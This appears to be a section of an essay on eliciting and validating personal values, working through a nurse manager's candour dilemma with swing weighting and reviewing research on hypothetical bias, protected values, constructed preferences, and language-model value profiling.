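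Suppose the patient who received the wrong dose is still on Ruth's ward. He is sleeping badly, and he asks her what happened. Three things matter to Ruth here: candour, her staff's trust in her, and the patient's calm. The interviewer takes her through the choice like this:

1. List the options. Ruth could tell him everything today. She could say only that the dose was wrong. Or she could speak to the nurse first, then tell him tomorrow that someone had decided to skip a check, without saying who.
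2. For each value, describe the worst and best results that these options could have. For candour, the worst is that he learns only that the dose was wrong, and the best is that he hears the whole story today. For trust, the nurses might stop telling Ruth about near misses for several months, or carry on as they do now. For calm, he might lie awake for a week, afraid of every injection, or be no more worried than he already is.
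3. Have Ruth imagine that all three results are the worst ones, and that she can change just one of them to the best. She picks candour, and that change, or swing, gets 100 points.
4. Ask which swing she would choose next, and how much it is worth compared with the first. She gives 60 points to trust and 40 to calm.
5. Divide each number by the total, 200. The weights are 0.5 for candour, 0.3 for trust and 0.2 for calm.
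6. Score each option from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) on each value, multiply by the weights and add up.

| Option | Candour (0.5) | Staff's trust (0.3) | Patient's calm (0.2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell him everything today | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Say only that the dose was wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Speak to the nurse, then tell him tomorrow | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.68 |

Ruth gives candour the most weight, but telling him everything is no better overall than telling him almost nothing, because trust and calm together matter as much to her as candour does. "Honesty is what matters most to me" could therefore be true of her in this choice and still not determine which option she should take.

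The interviewer can also use the tie to check Ruth's points, by asking whether she would be content to toss a coin between the first two options. If not, some of her points are wrong and she should change them. Giving trust 50 points instead of 60 would put the full account ahead of near-silence, and giving it 70 would put near-silence ahead. The third option wins in all these cases, so Ruth can be fairly confident about it even if she is unsure of her points.

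Adding up the scores assumes that the value of one thing doesn't depend on the others. That may be false for Ruth, who said in her earlier interview that she waits when a family has just had bad news, because they won't take anything in. If the patient is too frightened to follow what she says, a full account today may have very little value as candour. The interviewer should ask whether Ruth would still give that swing 100 points if the patient were that frightened.

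### Why "how important is honesty?" has no clear answer

Now suppose a doctor has already told the patient that someone skipped a check. The worst Ruth can do is add nothing, so less candour is at stake. If the remaining swing in candour is worth half as much to her, it gets 50 points, while trust and calm keep their 60 and 40. The weights become 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, so her staff's trust now has the largest weight. The weight on candour is 0.33 instead of 0.5 because this choice puts less of it at risk, not because Ruth has changed her mind about honesty.

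Asking how important honesty is without giving amounts is therefore like asking whether petrol matters more than bread. Ruth can answer only by imagining some amounts, and the interviewer won't know which ones. Parnell and Trainor (2009) point out that weights depend on both importance and the range of possible results, and say that many analysts who don't know the underlying mathematics use importance alone.

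Ordinary respondents make the same mistake. Two experiments in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* tested whether people gave something more weight when the range at stake was larger. They did not when they judged importance directly. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports that people adjusted their weights too little under both methods it tested, though the error was smaller when researchers inferred the weights statistically than when people stated them as ratios. Weights were no better when people had no range in front of them and relied on their own sense of a typical one.

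*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reports that people often judge value by an idea of importance that ignores how much of the good is involved, which describes a platitude fairly well. The interviewer can check for this by repeating the exercise with a smaller amount of candour, such as whether to tell the patient that the check was due at six. If Ruth still gives it 100 points, she is probably scoring the word "honesty". The interviewer shouldn't use those points to predict anything, but they don't show that Ruth is less sincere than other people, since most people also adjust too little.

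### When a stated value meets a price

Ruth's points are still hypothetical, since she loses nobody's trust by giving trust 60 points. Economists have measured how much this matters when the sacrifice is money. They ask some people what they would pay for something, such as protecting a forest, and have others actually pay. People usually offer more when they don't have to pay, a difference economists call hypothetical bias.

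The size of the bias depends on how researchers summarise it. Economists commonly say that people overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, Murphy, Allen and colleagues combined 28 studies that had used the same method for hypothetical and real payments. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, but a few ratios were very high, which raises the average much more than the median. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, with 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of two. A university news release, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018), gives the same figure in describing *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018), a review of 131 studies. A typical study probably finds a moderate overstatement,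 and some find a very large one.

The best-known remedy is a "cheap talk" script, in which the researcher explains before the question that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and asks respondents to answer as if they had to hand over the money. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (2019), a review of 67 studies, found that such scripts lowered the stated amounts by about 20 per cent on average, though findings on their usefulness varied between studies. For people who would really pay £10, a 20 per cent cut nearly corrects an answer of £13.50, bringing it down to £10.80, but an answer of £20 falls only to £16, which is still far too high. Because everyone is asked to be cautious, people whose answers were already accurate may lower them too.

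Murphy and colleagues found that asking people to choose, rather than name a figure, helped reduce the bias. An interviewer might therefore ask Ruth a yes-or-no question about whether she would sign a full report if it meant a formal complaint from her staff, instead of asking how much trouble she would accept for the sake of honesty. The interviewer can also warn her that most people overestimate what they would put up with.

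These ratios don't apply directly to honesty, because the studies measured what people would pay for goods, while Ruth's candour would bring her colleagues' resentment or a difficult afternoon. But she has the same reason to overstate, since she gets credit for saying she would make the sacrifice without having to make it. A real choice is better evidence than a hypothetical one, and Ruth may have one if the hospital lets managers amend their incident reports. The interviewer can ask whether she wants to amend hers.

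### People who refuse to trade

Some people won't give points. Suppose Ruth says, "I'd never lie to a patient, whatever the benefit." In swing weighting, she would have to give candour 100 points and everything else none, which gives candour a weight of 1. Psychologists call a value *protected*, or sacred, when the person thinks no amount of anything else could justify giving it up.

Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, suspected that many people who say a value should never be traded off haven't thought about exceptions. They cite an American survey in which 89 per cent of people agreed with "free speech for all no matter what their views might be", but only 29 per cent would let groups such as the Nazis and the Ku Klux Klan appear on public television. They acknowledge that some respondents may believe free speech doesn't include a right to television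 time, so they had people find their own exceptions.

In the first experiment, an interviewer read 50 students a list of thirteen acts, such as felling an old forest or buying clothes made by young children, and asked whether any benefit could be great enough to make each one acceptable. The students said no to 57 per cent. When asked to think of such a benefit, they came up with one for about half of the acts they had ruled out, but changed only about 10 per cent of their refusals. In a later online experiment, the share of values that people protected from any trade-off fell from 48 to 34 per cent after they tried to think of exceptions, while their answers about values they hadn't reconsidered barely changed. In another experiment, the share fell only from 57 to 54 per cent, which could have been chance.

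Baron and Leshner found that some people backed down when they thought of an exception to a protected value, but most of the refusals remained. Their figures support a more modest claim than their conclusion that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". The instructions also suggested that people might not have meant what they said, so some participants may have backed down out of politeness. Baron and Leshner add that their results do not show how people behave.

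Lowering the stakes worked better. In an experiment about genetically engineered wheat, some people said that a harm, such as the extinction of a wild plant, was acceptable only if there was no chance of it. They still approved the wheat in 43 per cent of cases when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, but in only about 8 per cent when the chance of harm was 1 in 10. Someone who gave a value infinite weight should refuse at either probability. These people may have treated 1 in 10 million as zero, but a further experiment found that the amount of harm mattered as well as its probability. People who call a value absolute seem to be thinking of a serious violation, so the interviewer can start with a trivial one and make it more serious until Ruth refuses.

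The psychologist Philip Tetlock takes refusals more seriously. In his view, some people sincerely regard certain values as sacred, and a question that sets such a value against money can itself offend them. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend a million dollars to save a child's life. They thought worse of him if he saved the child after long thought than if he did so immediately. When he had to choose between two children, they approved of his taking time. If merely considering a price makes a person look bad, Ruth has good reason to refuse the question before she has thought about it.

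Some of Baron's work supports Tetlock on sincerity. Baron and Leshner report earlier evidence that protected values are not just posturing, and think that people who break them may feel guilty because the values are real. *Protected Values* (1997) proposes that these values are absolute rules about actions, not consequences. Someone with a protected value about forests may refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if her refusal won't save a tree. Pointing out a greater benefit doesn't answer her, because she never claimed that refusing would bring the best result. Refusing a trade-off can also be a reasonable objection to the method. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued in 1993 that cost-benefit analysis ignores the possibility that people value some goods as unique and irreplaceable.

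An interviewer who gets a refusal should therefore remove money from the question before deciding that the person is being unreasonable. People find it easier to give up some of a thing to get more of it. In Baron and Leshner's online experiment, participants reconsidered 51 refusals. They thought of an exception of the same kind, such as giving up some lives to save more, for 20 of these, and named a different kind of benefit for only nine. (They had just answered questions about such trades, which may have suggested the idea.) Ruth has already made a trade like this. By her own account, she left the nurse's decision out of the report so that her staff would go on being honest with her.

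Rules of this kind also apply more to what people do than to what they fail to do. Ruth's refusal was about lying, and she checked her report for anything untrue. She may have an absolute rule against false statements and only an ordinary concern about leaving things out. The interviewer can test this by asking whether she would tell the patient on the ward that the check took place if it would let him sleep, and whether she would leave out that someone had skipped it. If she immediately refuses the first but bargains over the second, the interviewer should record an absolute rule against false statements and use points only for what she leaves unsaid.

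## Checking whether an elicited value is in use or was made up on the spot

Ruth gave 100 points to telling her patient the whole story and 60 to keeping her staff's trust. She had probably never compared the two before, so she may have made up the 60 when the interviewer asked for it. The same may be true of her reasons, her ladder and the card about setting people straight. She was trying to be helpful each time, and would probably have answered even without a settled view.

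### Whether there is anything to find

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff raised this doubt in the title of a 1991 article, "Value elicitation: is there anything in there?" One of his examples is a survey that asked people to recall the last time they had tired easily and to say what they would have paid to end the tiredness at once. Few people can have had a price in mind before they were asked, but it isn't hard to come up with one. Researchers read too much into the answer if they assume that the price was there all along, but they will dismiss meaningful answers if they assume that people never have anything to report.

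Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, uses a joke about three baseball umpires to illustrate three views of how people report their values. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, just as people might measure their values with some error, like a body temperature. The second calls them as they are, as if people knew their values as well as their multiplication tables. The third says "they ain't nothing till I call them", which represents the view that people often construct a value while answering the question. Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third view best.

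Much of that evidence comes from gambling. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, for example, the safe bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24, while the long shot had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. People split about evenly when choosing between them. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88 per cent asked more for the long shot, including 87 per cent of those who had just chosen the safe bet.

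Such a person can lose money without playing a bet. Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. An experimenter sells her the long shot for 12, swaps it for the safe bet, which she likes better, and buys that back for 8. She now has neither bet and is 4 chips poorer, and the experimenter can repeat the trades.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result. They designed a study to address thirteen objections to it, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated the reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money when they were inconsistent. This could mean that people discovered what they wanted, or only that they learned to give consistent answers.

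Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found in 1990 that only about 10 per cent of preference reversals came from circular preferences. In the rest, choosing and pricing gave different answers, mostly because people priced the long shot higher than their own choices implied. Asking for a price seems to draw attention to the money on offer. With non-cash prizes such as a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent.

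Asking people to choose can also bias their answers towards platitudes. Slovic describes an experiment in which people compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41 per cent of them reversed their preference in this way. The researchers thought that people look for reasons when they choose, and that the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler. In a problem about road safety, 67 per cent chose the programme that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4 per cent would have chosen that programme. If the interviewer asks Ruth to choose between honesty and a quiet shift, she may pick honesty because she can defend it. If the interviewer asks how much overtime she would work for each, she might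 offer more for the quiet shift.

Neither answer is more clearly Ruth's real preference than the other. In *Knowing What You Want* (1980), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein warned that a procedure for eliciting values can shape those values and also make them look clearer than they are.

These findings are consistent with people having values. Slovic applies the constructive view to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as choosing a job or a surgical treatment. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, say that people construct specific preferences from more basic values because nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. Ruth could therefore have valued honesty for thirty years and still have made up the 60 points that afternoon. Satterfield starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that people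 have values but lack chances to express them. Both views could be right about Ruth, who may be applying a long-held general concern to this patient for the first time.

### How a constructed value can still be the person's own

If questioning always helps to create the answer, an interviewer can at least help to create it well. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, compare people who elicit values to architects who build "a defensible expression of value" rather than archaeologists who dig one up. They were writing about surveys that ask what a wetland is worth, and recommended breaking the question into parts and weighing each one openly. A respondent can then see where her answer came from and change it.

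Convictions often begin in an argument or a book. If a conversation leads Ruth to see that a true sentence can mislead a family, and she goes on correcting such sentences for years, it would be odd to say that the value isn't hers because she formed it during an interview. Slovic similarly argues that one patient choosing a treatment may reason like a decision theorist and another quite differently, and that both justifications can be legitimate if "thoughtfully derived".

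But people can also think carefully to find an excuse. Ruth might reflect for an hour and conclude that leaving facts out of reports is kind. Her careful thought makes the conclusion more clearly her own, but it doesn't show that she will follow it when it stops being convenient.

The person asking about a value can also influence the answer. Fischhoff and colleagues point out that advertisers and politicians try to manipulate the same influences that counsellors have to understand when they help people work out what they want. The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whose work Slovic discusses, saw this problem in medicine. If a patient forms a preference while the doctor describes the options, the doctor is helping to form it, and must do so knowingly and without dominating the patient. MacLean offered no simple rules for this. One safeguard is to describe the choice in more than one way, such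 as saying both that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation and that 10 die, and see whether the patient's preference changes.

An interviewer should therefore check whether the value affected anything before the interview and whether it affects anything afterwards. A value that Ruth first formed in the interview fails the first check but may pass the second. Each of the four common tests can pass a value that was made up on the spot or fail one that is in use.

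| Test | What a pass suggests | How a made-up value can pass | How a value in use can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | She accepts the description now | It flatters her, or someone talked her into it | The wording is poor, or the value embarrasses her |
| Stability on retest | Her answer doesn't depend on one day's mood | She remembers it, or adopted it after the interview | Her circumstances have changed |
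| Later choices | The value, or something that goes with it, affects what she does | Rules or incentives lead everyone to the same choice | No occasion arose, she didn't think of it, or something outweighed it |
| A second method | Her answer doesn't depend on one way of asking | Both methods draw on the same self-image | The methods concern different situations |

### Endorsement

People readily endorse descriptions of themselves. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what he said were individual personality sketches. They rated the sketches' accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average, although everyone had received the same text. This makes it hard to interpret the finding that 89 per cent of participants in the 2024 interview trial felt well represented. A card that says someone is honest but tactful would suit nearly everyone, so few people would reject it.

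In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with an AI companion for several weeks. As a control, a language model then answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two questions were general, such as what the wealthy owe to society, and participants had written the other three. The model gave four answers to each question, one based on the person's chats, one on their scores in a values questionnaire, one on the opposite of the person and one on random values. Participants read the answers without labels and rated how much each was like them, from 1 to 6.

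On the participants' own questions, the answers based on chats averaged 4.83, those based on the questionnaire 4.62, and the opposite answers 2.27. The random answers averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some participants gave these a fair score because they were "nice", or general enough to fit anyone's values. People can evidently recognise an account that is wrong about them, but they also give considerable credit to one that has nothing to do with them. The ratings also reflected both what an answer said and how it sounded, so familiar phrasing could raise the score of a mistaken view.

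A fluent explanation can also change a person's mind. One man in the study had given 5 out of 6 to wanting his country to be secure and stable. The model gave him 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it, though the subject had never come up in his chats. When he read the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true." Yun and colleagues treat this as a case of trusting the machine too much. His original 5 may also have been a platitude, since a secure and stable country is easy to approve of. He endorsed both scores, so his agreement with the explanation doesn't show which was right.

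Ruth's interviewer can use the same control by mixing her card with three equally flattering cards from other people and asking which is hers, rather than asking whether her card describes her. Someone who couldn't recognise her own card would pick it one time in four by chance. If Ruth says that all four sound like her, her earlier approval of her own card is little evidence that it describes her in particular.

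Corrections are better evidence than approval, especially when they make the description less flattering. Ruth asked the interviewer to remove the line about being open with everyone, which someone who only wanted to be admired would have kept.

### Asking again later

A value that Ruth made up on the spot may be gone in a month, so repeating the interview can catch it. But a platitude will easily pass this test, because Ruth will say "honesty" every time she is asked what she values. The interviewer therefore needs to check the details, such as what she looks for when she talks to a family.

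Getting the same answer after a short delay is weak evidence that a value is in use. The shifts in political attitudes that Strandberg and his colleagues produced by a trick would have passed a retest after a week. Repeating a question in the same words is also a weak check, because any bias in the wording will affect both answers. Stable answers can also contradict each other. Slovic mentions that some gamblers kept choosing one bet while putting a higher price on the other, even when this cost them money.

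It helps to wait long enough for Ruth to forget her wording, then have someone else ask about a different incident. If her answers differ, the interviewer should check whether the difference changes any decision. Suppose Ruth gives her staff's trust 35 points one month and 75 the next, with candour still at 100 and the patient's calm at 40. Telling the patient everything scores 0.57 against 0.43 for near-silence in the first month, but 0.47 against 0.53 in the second. Speaking to the nurse first and telling the patient the next day scores 0.69 and then 0.67, the highest both times, so the change in her points doesn't change which option comes out best.

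An answer may also change because the person's situation has changed. If the hospital has just dismissed a nurse for an error she admitted, Ruth has good reason to worry more about her staff's trust than she did in the spring.

### Later choices

The largest body of experiments on whether eliciting values helps people choose by them comes from medicine. Patients deciding about surgery or screening may do a values clarification exercise, in which they rate what matters to them, list pros and cons or weigh one outcome against another. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman et al., 2021) combined the results of 43 randomised trials of such exercises. Patients who did one were about 4 percentage points less likely to make a choice that conflicted with their values (margin of error 2 to 6 points). They also felt slightly less torn about the decision, by 0.2 standard deviations.

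The effect is small, but randomisation makes it hard to attribute to differences between people who do the exercises and people who don't. It is less clear where the values came from. To judge whether a choice fits a patient's values, researchers usually rely on the patient's own statement of them. If the exercise led her to say that she wanted to avoid surgery, and she then avoided it, they would count this as a success whether or not she had cared about avoiding surgery beforehand. On the constructive view, a good exercise should produce this result, but a persuasive leaflet could produce it too.

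Exercises based on multicriteria decision analysis, the family of methods that includes swing weighting, led to choices that fit patients' values better than other kinds of exercise did. These methods can show a patient which option scores best on her own weights, so some patients may just have taken the advice. It would be useful to know whether they were glad they did a year later, and Witteman and her colleagues ask researchers to report regret in future trials.

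Therapists need to compare what people say they value with what they do, even when there is no particular decision to examine. The Valued Living Questionnaire, which Kelly Wilson and colleagues published in 2010, covers ten areas of life, such as family, work and friendship. A person rates each area twice from 1 to 10, first for how important it is to her and then for how consistently she has acted on her values in that area over the past week. The scorer multiplies the two numbers for each area and averages the products.

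Multiplying the importance rating by the consistency rating hides the gap between them, which is what an interviewer most wants to see. A woman who rates her family 10 for importance and 3 for consistency scores 30, and so does a woman who rates hers 5 and 6. The first says her family matters as much as anything could but admits she has hardly acted on that, while the second has a moderate commitment and lives up to it. The interviewer should keep the two ratings separate and ask the first woman about her gap of 7.

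That gap still rests on one person's self-report. Ruth could give herself 9 for consistency because every sentence in her reports was true. A week is also short, and if no errors occurred on the ward that week, her honesty would not have been tested. A low rating is more informative than a high one, because people seldom exaggerate how far they fall short.

An interviewer who can watch later choices should first write down a prediction that could fail. Almost any manager would file incident reports, so predicting that Ruth will file hers tests very little. A better prediction is that she will correct a family's false impression before anyone asks her to, which is much more likely to fail. If she does correct it, she is acting on the value now, but she may not have been before the interview, because the interview itself may have changed her.

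### A second method

Choosing and pricing can give opposite answers, so an interviewer who uses only one method can't tell how much of the answer came from the question. Adding a second method will often reveal a disagreement, which the person can then help resolve. In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel held two forums on long-term energy policy with members of the West German public, combining group discussion with formal weighting of the kind Ruth did with her points. The values participants expressed informally conflicted with those the weighting produced, and the participants resolved the conflicts themselves.

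Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when both rely on what a person tells an interviewer. If Ruth thinks of herself as honest, she will sound honest in a story, a laddering interview and a questionnaire. A record she made for some other purpose is more independent. Two studies from 2026 used language models to look for values in such records.

Yun and colleagues had 20 people in their twenties chat with an AI companion called Day. The researchers instructed Day to be a curious friend and did not mention values in its instructions. The participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, on topics ranging from gaming to guilt over a PhD. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, which measures 19 values. A language model then read each person's chats and answered the same 57 questions on their behalf.

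On a six-point scale, the model's answers matched the person's own exactly 30.1 per cent of the time and came within one point 63.6 per cent of the time. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people rate most values highly and a model that answered 5 to everything would come within one point of every 4, 5 or 6. For the freedom to develop one's own ideas, 74.6 per cent of answers were within a point, but agreement corrected for chance was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The highest corrected scores were 0.48 for humility and 0.41 for achievement. Overall, the model's scores and people's own correlated at about 0.58. Some of this correlation may reflect the model's general information about people, such as that most put kindness above power.

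Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one from the questionnaire and one from the model. Fifteen of the 20 preferred the questionnaire's. Those who preferred the model's gave some plausible reasons. One had misread several questions, and another thought Koreans tend to pick the middle of a scale.

The model's evidence was sometimes poor. It concluded that one man didn't care about wealth partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab. But a woman who had given caring for nature a 5 accepted the gap when the model gave her a 2. She said she does care a lot but isn't doing much about it, and that admission is more useful to an interviewer than either score.

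Talking to a chatbot for a study is still unusual. *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) instead used messages that people had already sent to friends, family and colleagues. Eighteen people supplied 79 chat logs. The software split each log wherever two hours passed without a message, and a language model rated how strongly the person had expressed each of Schwartz's ten values in each stretch of conversation. The model could also report no evidence for a value, so that a value that didn't come up wasn't treated as one the person didn't care about.

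So each person got a separate profile for each relationship. To test whether the profiles differed by more than chance, Koo and colleagues set aside some conversations and had the software predict, from the values alone, which relationship each one came from. It was right 36.8 per cent of the time, against 23.0 per cent for random guessing. This shows that the profiles differ, but the differences don't always reflect a change in the person's priorities. One participant belonged to a group devoted to finishing video games as fast as possible, and his high score for achievement there mainly reflected what the group talked about.

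Before they saw any results, participants also said whether they agreed with statements such as "I show more achievement toward my adviser than toward my friends". Excluding neutral answers, their answers matched the direction of the difference the software had found 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is fairly good evidence, because the results could not yet have persuaded anyone. But the questionnaire covered only the largest differences the software had found for each person, so it provides little evidence about small ones.

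Participants who looked at the conversations behind their scores accepted some scores and rejected others. One woman was surprised to score high on self-direction with her boss, but she reread the messages and realised how much freedom he gave her. One man objected that the model had interpreted his effort to finish a task as concern for the group, when he "just wanted to get things done". In another chat, the model took an inside joke about *The Exorcist* literally. One participant noticed that he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested. Another said that he phoned his father about anything important, so their messages contained little of it.

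Koo and colleagues don't regard any of these profiles as more authentic than the others, so two sources in the test can disagree without either being wrong. A man in the study led one group project and was an ordinary member of another. He showed more power and less benevolence in the project he led, and he put this down to what each role required. An interviewer who had seen only one of the projects would have missed this difference.

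Both studies were small, had mostly young participants, and compared words only with other words. Someone can be as insincere in a message to a friend as in an interview, although she has less reason to prepare the message. For Ruth, an old email to a family would be a good second source if she and the family agreed to its use, and no one would need a language model to read it.

### A checklist for Ruth

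The interviewer returns to the card called "Setting people straight" and works through five questions.

1. Can Ruth pick it out? The interviewer mixes it with three cards from other managers. She finds her own, and says that one called "Standing by your people" is nearly as close. The interviewer keeps both.
2. Does she say it again? Two months later, a different interviewer asks about another incident. Ruth again describes a family that had settled on the wrong explanation. This time she gives her staff's trust 35 points, so the interviewer stops relying on the 60.
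3. Did it affect anything before the interview? The family liaison officer remembers the missing scan, and confirms that Ruth told the patient's son about it before anyone had asked her to.
4. Does the card predict what she does? Before looking, the interviewer writes down that Ruth will correct families in person but leave her staff's decisions out of her reports. She has since corrected two families unprompted. Three of her four reports on staff errors leave out a decision that mattered.
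5. What does she make of the mismatch? The interviewer lays the reports next to the card. "I'd tell them to their faces," Ruth says. "I never thought of them reading it."

The interviewer records the card as a value in use, limited to conversations with families. Ruth adds that she wants her reports to meet the same standard. The interviewer writes this on a separate line with the date, because she first said it that afternoon and has not had a report to write since.
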